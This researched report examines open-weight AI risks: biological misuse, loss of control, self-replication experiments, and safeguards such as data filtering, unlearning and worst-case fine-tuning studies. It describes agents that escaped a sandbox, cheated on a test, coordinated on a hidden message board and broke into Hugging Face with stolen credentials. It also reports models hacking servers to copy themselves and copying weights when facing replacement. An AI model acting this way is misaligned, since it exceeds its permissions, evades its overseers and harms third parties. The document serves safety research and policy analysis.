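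This inference could be wrong for several reasons. The AISI study behind the four-to-seven-month range tested only hacking, and an open model can match a closed one on a general index with less knowledge of virology. As with hacking, classifiers may keep dangerous material out of the answers that competitors train on, which would lengthen the lag. Further training on virology papers could shorten it. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for policymakers, claims that such training could make an open model "dramatically more capable" in dangerous areas but gives no measurements. OpenAI tested this possibility before it released its gpt-oss models.

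Reaching Opus 4's level would also not prove that an open model can help a novice make a weapon, because participants in the trial used Opus 4 and gained little. But the dates show that open models probably reached, about a year ago, the point at which closed developers consider extra protection prudent for their own products.

### What tests of open models have found

Few public studies have examined the biological abilities of open models from 2026. Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models and found that they were "quite comparable" to the leading models and that their safeguards could be removed cheaply. SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 lagged by only a few months in biology.

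CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two tests of general scientific knowledge. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the model scored 91.4 per cent, between Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9) and Mythos Preview (92.9). On harder problems from science olympiads, it scored 74.5 per cent, against 83.0 for Mythos Preview. The open model was therefore close to the closed ones in general science, though neither test measures the ability to troubleshoot a failing virology experiment.

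CAISI also asked models a separate set of sensitive biology questions, which GLM-5.2 answered more readily than American models did. The testers measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct. Accuracy seems to have mattered most in the laboratory trial, since a detailed but wrong answer can waste weeks of a novice's time. The studies are good evidence that open models have broad scientific knowledge and will share it, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone could follow the advice and succeed.

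### Biological design models

Open biological design models matter here alongside language models. They work directly with DNA, proteins or other molecules, and scientists use them to predict the effects of a change or to propose new sequences. A prominent example is Evo 2, which was trained on the DNA of a wide range of organisms and has public weights.

Dickson quotes a January 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which cites Evo 2 as a sign of how fast such tools are improving. The study warns that future versions could help people develop new or more harmful pathogens and evade existing safeguards. Homeland Security Newswire cites scientists who raised similar concerns in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2025 and argued that developers should build protections into the tools from the start.

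A design model is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask for and can test the result. It therefore does less than a chatbot to increase the number of possible attackers, but it could make an expert's attack much worse. Righetti estimates that adding the discovery of dangerous viruses to his scenario of AI coaching raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. A language model could also combine the two risks by helping a less experienced person operate a design tool.

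The evidence for harm is still thin. The warning about Evo 2 concerns its successors. To turn a sequence on a computer into a working pathogen, someone has to make it and test whether it behaves as predicted, and many designs will not.

### How many people would try

Successful biological attacks have been very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, says there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it. The article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

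If biological attacks are rare because almost nobody wants to kill at random on a huge scale, open models that gave everyone the knowledge would change little. If they are rare because the people who want to carry them out don't know how, a capable open model could remove the main obstacle. Amodei takes the second view. He fears that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if mass killing became easy, one of them would eventually do it.

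Amodei's argument does not require the motive to be common, because a tiny share of a very large population can be enough. In Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, about 0.06 per million science graduates would make an attempt in a given year, as would about 0.02 per million of the much larger group without science degrees. If all 220 million people he considers could make a virus, those rates would produce about five attempts a year. The rates are educated guesses, and no evidence suggests that models have come close to removing the knowledge barrier to that extent.

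Some groups have had the motive to cause mass harm. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people working on biological risks often point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The article also describes University of Cambridge research on the militant group Boko Haram, whose members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. Violent groups have therefore used AI for technical help, and closed models have not always stopped them. But nerve gas and explosives are not contagious, and a group with political aims has reason to avoid a disease that could spread to its own supporters.

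All five cases of suspicious biology work that Anthropic found on its service involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, described the users to The New York Times as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm. It points out that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, as in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

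A trial with novices cannot measure what trained scientists gain from a model, because trained scientists need no help with basic technique. Anthropic thinks its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it no longer gives that assurance about its current models. The main advantage of an open model for a state laboratory may be privacy.

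### Why defence may be slower than attack

The argument that open models help defenders is weaker in biology than in software. A vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time, whereas a software fix can reach millions of computers at once.

In a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei worried that sufficiently capable models could let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence, he said, would take years even in the best case, and he compared it to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines.

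The comparison is persuasive once a contagious agent has begun to spread, but less so before then, because the attacker also has to do slow physical work. In the trial, novices who had a laboratory, materials and help from the best models of the time mostly failed to make even a harmless virus in eight weeks. Amodei is describing a model that could overcome this difficulty, and his claim about speed depends on such a model existing.

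Defenders also have more time than the comparison with vaccines implies. Suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous DNA, and investigators can detect preparations before anyone releases a pathogen. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters Dickson criticises, expects much stronger AI systems to catch such plots, though that would require surveillance that does not yet exist. AI may shorten vaccine development too. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. But even with faster design, clinical trials and manufacture would still be slow, and open models can do little to speed up either.

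Amodei wants mandatory tests before release to decide whether a model, open or closed, is too dangerous. Such tests can measure what a model knows and how well it guides people through harmless laboratory work, but not how many people would use it to cause harm. A developer would therefore have to decide whether to publish the weights without knowing one of the largest factors in the risk.

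## Loss of control when anyone can run the model

Loss of control, unlike misuse, can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or web browser. Loss of control occurs when an agent pursues goals its operator did not set, or when the operator can no longer stop it. In a mild case, the agent breaks a rule to finish a task. Researchers worry most about an agent that copies itself to other machines and keeps running after its operator has tried to shut it down.

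### Dickson's argument

Most research on controlling AI systems assumes that whoever runs the system wants to keep control of it. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), Dickson argues that this assumption fails for open models. A laboratory's precautions apply only to the systems it runs, while an open model may have thousands of operators. Some will be careless, and others will give up control on purpose. In April 2023, for example, an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". It did no serious damage, but Dickson expects people to eventually try everything that agents make possible, however destructive.

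Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model (make it reliably behave as intended) because it is outside central control.

When Dickson asked several researchers in 2024 why they worried less about open models, most said they expected closed models to stay ahead. They reasoned that warning signs would then appear in a laboratory first, leaving the world time to stop the release of dangerous open models. Dickson objects that the laboratory might keep quiet, that researchers do not agree on what counts as a warning sign, and that other developers might go on publishing anyway. He also argues that a single capable open model would create roughly the same risk as many.

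Buck Shlegeris, who researches methods of controlling AI, replied that he studies methods for cautious developers because only cautious developers would use them. He does not assume that everyone will be cautious, and he expects well-controlled systems to help defend against those that aren't.

In a later essay, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...*, Dickson calls loss of control "essentially guaranteed" once open models match the closed ones that already worry their developers. Someone will almost certainly run such a model without precautions. Whether an agent then acts against its operator's wishes depends on the model and the task, and Dickson does not show how often that would happen. But an agent that follows instructions could also cause harm if its operator deliberately gives it a destructive goal and full autonomy.

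### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find software flaws and build working attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do.

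The agents could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get onto the internet. They also left each other messages in its folders, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

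On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for help with the test, and most had already found the right answer by cheating. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. It did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

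The intrusion still fits the definition of loss of control. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group, a goal OpenAI had not set. One hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted its approval. Others refused to take part.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. After a security alert on 27 June, the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack on Hugging Face the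 next day.

OpenAI then stopped the test runs and quarantined the research model's weights. The operator of an open model could stop its own agents, but not anyone else's.

The incident partly supports Dickson's objections. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, soon after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The public learned only later that there had been warning signs in May. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Other developers also kept publishing weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's a month later.

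### Why open models might behave differently

The intrusion shows that a laboratory can lose control of its agents despite taking precautions. OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to its own training and test, so open models would not necessarily do the same.

During training, the research model had been rewarded for increasingly elaborate cheating, and its agents had been able to use an earlier version of the message board. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. Another developer's model might have none of these habits. Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating in its tests, so cheating is not unique to OpenAI's models, but it is far less serious than a coordinated break-in.

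The test also rewarded persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents most responsible for the incident also used extremely large amounts of reasoning.

In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Whoever runs an open model chooses its software and instructions, so a careless operator might recreate a problem that a careful one could mostly avoid.

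OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon. If OpenAI is right, these models will be able to carry out a similar attack, but whether they attempt one will depend on how people train and run them.

### The hardware and its cost

A rogue agent needs a computer that can run its model. Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes. It uses only about 103 billion of them for each token, but different tokens use different weights, so the full set normally has to stay in memory.

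AMD (2026) ran K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. Each chip has 288 gibibytes of memory, of which the weights took up 191. AMD estimates that a text of one million tokens would need about 14 more gibibytes per chip, but it tested the model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and makes no claims about speed.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a production service, according to the hosting company Northflank. A single agent does not need a system built for many customers, but even volunteers' compressed versions of the model require several data-centre chips, according to Thunder Compute.

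Renting avoids the cost of buying this hardware. In *Kimi K3*, the rental company Vast.ai offers access to suitable hardware on demand. Prices vary, but if each chip cost 5 dollars an hour, an eight-chip server would cost

8 × $5 × 24 = $960 a day, or about $29,000 a month.

This would be expensive for an agent that has to earn its own money, but affordable for many companies and criminal groups.

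The cost of running the model limits some kinds of misuse more than others. A commenter on Dickson's first essay pointed out that open weights give weaker groups access to a model but not to the computing power needed to use it on a large scale. But instructions for making a weapon and some help with laboratory mistakes require very little computation. At the assumed price, six hours on the server would cost $240.

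An operation with as many agents as the Hugging Face intrusion would cost far more. AMD set up its server to handle up to 64 requests at once, so running 1,200 agents simultaneously would take about 19 servers and cost roughly $18,000 a day. Agents working with long texts would probably need more servers. A government could afford this, but most individuals could not.

### Getting money, accounts and new machines

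An operator who deliberately gives up control of an agent can pay for its server and open the accounts it needs. Without that help, the agent would have to get the server and accounts itself. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills this requires, with tasks that include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

On 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access.

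AISI thought that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. An agent would have to complete every stage in sequence undetected. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, its overall chance would be 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. Real tasks are also harder than AISI's simplified ones.

But an agent may not need to open accounts under a false identity. OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials, and Amazon found criminals whose agents paid for their work with stolen API keys. Owners can cancel stolen credentials, so an agent that relied on them would have to keep finding new ones.

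### Tests of the whole process

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into another machine and copy a model onto it. Each agent's task was to attack a server with a known type of flaw, obtain its login details, and install a working copy of the model and the software that runs it. The closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied the weights of an open Qwen model instead.

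| Model | Weights | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 36 | 33% |

The percentages leave out refusals. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, but an operator can remove an open model's refusals.

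Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single data-centre chip, also completed a chain of three attacks. Starting from a machine in Canada, it copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next server without human help, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The researchers had made the task easy by giving every server one simple flaw and no further defences, and by giving those in the chain a chip powerful enough to run the model. Most vulnerable web servers have no such chip. Larger models also take longer to copy. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying K3 would take about three and a half hours, while copying a 27-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight would take about seven minutes.

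An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights to make a full copy of itself, but one running on an open model can download them. In some of the experiments, agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face without any suggestion that they should.

These tests measure whether a model can replicate when someone tells it to. AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) placed 21 agents in realistic work settings without telling them to replicate, and found that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues also cite experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. These attempts show that models can start to replicate without a direct order, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

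### Which limits are weakening

Models increasingly have the technical skill needed to spread. In Air and colleagues' test, the success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. AISI later found that the open GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, so newer open models may also replicate more reliably than the Qwen models did. Air and colleagues did not test GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

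Models also need less hardware than before to reach a given level of skill. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained full control of the target server in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for its predecessor, which has the same number of weights. The largest models still need expensive servers, so a rogue agent would probably spread more easily using a smaller, weaker model. It would need continued access to rare machines to run on the strongest model, and the owners of those machines would probably notice the extra use.

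Money and identity checks had already become weaker barriers by summer 2025, though only in AISI's simplified tests. There is much less evidence about how long a rogue agent could survive once people tried to remove it. Nobody defended the servers in Air and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers ended the longest chain themselves.

Developers now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a reason for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it as a threshold for them. OpenAI still studies it but no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model. Researchers who expect laboratories to warn the world before open models become dangerous therefore cannot rely on self-replication to trigger a warning.

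The limits on an existing open model can also weaken after release. Another commenter on Dickson's essay gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, published in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had released about a thousand worked examples that could cheaply teach such a model to reason through problems at length. People who already had the weights could add this ability themselves.

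## Safeguards that stay in the weights, and tests before release

People can keep adding abilities to a model after its release, so a developer has to build any lasting protection into the weights beforehand. The developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, or train the finished model to forget it. They can also test how dangerous the model becomes when someone alters it, before deciding whether to publish it. The evidence is strongest for filtering the data. In the main experiment, models trained on little text about dangerous biology still did poorly on questions about it after 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But those models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. Most developers of open models report little beyond some data filtering.

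### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found later training rarely removes that knowledge. Filtering avoids this problem by removing dangerous documents from the training data before pretraining.

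O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data. About 92 per cent pass in this way.
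2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain dangerous material. It rejects those that score above a set threshold.

The word search is crude but takes little computation, and it means the classifier doesn't have to process hundreds of millions of harmless pages. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

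The researchers compared a strict version of the filter with a milder one. The strict version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage, which concentrates on high-quality and specialist text. The milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0 per cent of the documents there. Both versions removed a good deal of harmless science because the researchers preferred to discard too much rather than too little.

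The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous biology. The standard set of questions was a poor measure because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

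The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Filtering may mainly weaken performance on neighbouring subjects, which general tests barely cover. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about one billion weights and measured its loss, which rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general ones. A laboratory that wants an open model for ordinary biology might notice the weaker performance.

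### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. The best defences added after training withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

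Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either. The filtered models scored the same on sensitive biology after the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest alternative defences. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore less likely to weaken the protection by accident.

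O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps are a small obstacle in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about 170 dollars at 5 dollars an hour per chip. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

The researchers think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. They retrained their models on text from a collection that, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers more than 200,000 dollars to build. That collection is fairly harmless, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise, although nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. If material is the harder thing to obtain, filtering would work best against amateurs, because a state laboratory already has the experts and the data.

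A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it never learned, if someone supplies the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Many AI agents can search the web, so they can find such passages themselves. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

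The failure matters less than it might seem, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it. In the Boston laboratory trial, the novices had access to the whole internet and most still failed. A model is most useful for judging which sources to trust and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

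O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false information about biological threats. They expected this to strengthen the filter, but it brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the sensitive questions. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

### Evidence from other models

The results so far suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Models this small have no dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They marked individual tokens as medical and prevented the model from learning to predict them, rather than discarding whole documents. A history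 of a city could then stay in the training data without its paragraph on a cholera outbreak.

They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For the largest model, filtering tokens gave about a 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for filtering documents. The token-filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable decline in other subjects. The slowdown was smaller in smaller models. Rathi and Radford also found that a filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model has to understand a danger to refuse requests about it.

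The largest model in these experiments is still far smaller than the leading open models, and medicine is only a stand-in for weapons. OpenAI has published some evidence from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The company filtered that model's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several other biological sources. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two models did about equally well on biology.

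Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering. It is a weak test of filtering as O'Brien and colleagues practised it, because a model trained on half of a large literature can still learn most of its contents. But it shows that a developer can report reducing its biology data without making the model much less capable.

Developers of specialised biology models have also begun to leave sensitive data out of training, according to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). The developers of Evo 2, the open model trained on DNA, excluded certain viral genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that further training on those genomes can improve some of the abilities the exclusion was meant to limit. It is unclear how much protection the exclusion gave,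 because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the biology that worries developers fits this description. A model cannot infer from general text which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus, and the papers that report them use recognisable vocabulary.

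Hacking depends much more on general skill. To exploit a flaw in PHP, for example, a model has to understand how PHP manages memory, which a programmer also needs to know to repair the flaw. Filtering out all such material would make the model a poor programming assistant, which few developers would accept. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

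Models can also learn to hack without reading about it, as GLM-5.3 apparently did through further training in programming. To learn biology by the same trial and error, a model would need a laboratory, and each attempt could take weeks. When gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises, the cause was usually poor planning or misuse of tools, not ignorance of security, so developers who correct those general weaknesses will tend to make their models better at hacking too.

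Even in science, the filter has to cover a broad enough field. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing a whole domain gives lasting protection but removing a niche topic does not, presumably because a model can work out the missing topic from related material. Researchers do not yet know when a model can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents, or whether larger models need stricter filters because they learn more from each example the filter misses.

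Filtering appears to do little to improve how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed other researchers' experiments with removing toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness or compliance from almost any text, because it requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering would not prevent the loss of control described in the last section, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face lacked restraint rather than information.

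### Unlearning and training against tampering

A developer who has already trained a model can try to make it forget. Unlearning methods usually need two collections of text, one on the dangerous subject and one on everything the model should keep. In its simplest form, the training then adjusts the weights to minimise

error on harmless text − λ × error on dangerous text.

The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at the dangerous subject, and λ sets how strongly. If λ is too low, the knowledge survives, and if it is too high, the model's other abilities suffer.

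Circuit breaking uses a different objective, based on recordings of the model's internal activity as it processes text. Training keeps this activity the same for harmless text but pushes it in an unrelated direction for dangerous text, so that the model can no longer process the dangerous text.

Both methods mainly change how the model behaves on the day of release. Tamper-resistant training tries to plan for what happens next. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to restore the dangerous knowledge and minimises

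error on harmless text − λ × error on dangerous text after the simulated attempt.

The best-known example is TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented it as the first method to withstand the paper's own demanding tests. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other teams later found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. TAR also made the models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

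Other defences have fared similarly. Their inventors often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers try to break the defences, the best ones last several hundred training steps and many fail within dozens. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that breaking them takes minutes. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said it was hard to overstate how limited the progress had been.

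Part of the reason is that inventors test their methods against the attacks they have thought of, and an outsider can choose a different one. The methods may also share a more basic weakness, because training a finished model tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour over knowledge that remains in the model, and a little more training can expose that knowledge again.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a method but reports that it does not resist full fine-tuning. The developer can apply the same correction again after each round of fine-tuning. This works for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it does not protect a downloaded copy, because the copy's owner has no reason to reapply the correction.

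### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Other researchers intervene earlier, during training. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) directs what the model learns from dangerous documents into a chosen set of weights, then sets those weights to zero. A developer could keep the complete version for trusted users and publish the version with those weights zeroed. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) works on a trained model but also aims to prevent it from learning a forbidden subject later. It trains a disposable copy on that subject to find the parts of the network that respond most, then makes those parts of the real model hard to train.

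Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to filtering. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of the discarded documents as a warning signal. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the wrong direction on medical text. In simplified form,

new weights = old weights + c × η × g,

where g is the change that would increase the error on medical text fastest, η is the size of an ordinary training step, and c sets the strength of the suppression. They used a c of 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest.

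They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Weights in the model | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then unlearning | Filtering documents, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
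| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. Unlearning after pretraining added little at any size.

The totals are still small. Two million tokens are about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's original training text. The two million can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can quickly learn to predict the style and common vocabulary of medical papers without being able to answer hard questions about them. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining well beyond the point in the table, the suppressed models still did worse on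 medical questions than models trained with document filtering, though by the end they did no worse than models trained with token filtering.

A developer cannot skip such experiments by showing that the dangerous information is absent. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples of models that contain no information about a set of data and yet recover the corresponding ability in a single training step. How fast a model learns depends on more than the information it already contains. A guarantee would therefore also have to cover retraining, and nobody can list in advance every way an outsider might retrain a model.

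### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

If no safeguard in the weights is certain to hold, a developer needs to test how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute ranks such tests, along with data filtering, among the most important measures for open models. The testers need full access to the weights, because prompting the finished model mainly measures its refusals.

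OpenAI carried out such a study before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

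The training greatly improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four internal tests, the altered gpt-oss beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It remained below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests by SecureBio, its average was similar to o3's. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biological risk.

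In hacking, the extra training made no clear difference. Every version of gpt-oss matched o3 or did worse, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them, which is practical only for an attacker who can retry unnoticed.

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what other open models could already do. The altered version was generally the best open model at biology, and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests. But on most of the internal tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. The comparison probably exaggerated the altered version's lead, because OpenAI gave none of the other models the same extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that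 the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

The study addressed the right question, and few other developers have published an answer to it. Its results give only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers had small training datasets and used simple tools. They are also weak evidence about newer models such as Kimi K3, which completed a whole simulated attack about a year later.

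### A baseline that rises with each release

OpenAI's comparison with other open models tested marginal risk, and the baseline for such a test rises with each release. If every developer followed a rule that a new model may score at most 3 points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous ability, the best open model could still score 30 points higher after ten releases.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's baseline "a moving target" and object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own framework, without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues also warned about a series of small steps, and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

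An absolute limit would stop the drift, because a developer would keep the weights closed once the altered model passed a fixed level, such as OpenAI's "High", whatever its competitors had done. Such a limit is harder to defend when a competitor has already published a model above it. Marginal risk then fairly describes a second developer's position, because attackers can already use the published model, and holding back would prevent little immediate harm while giving up users and income.

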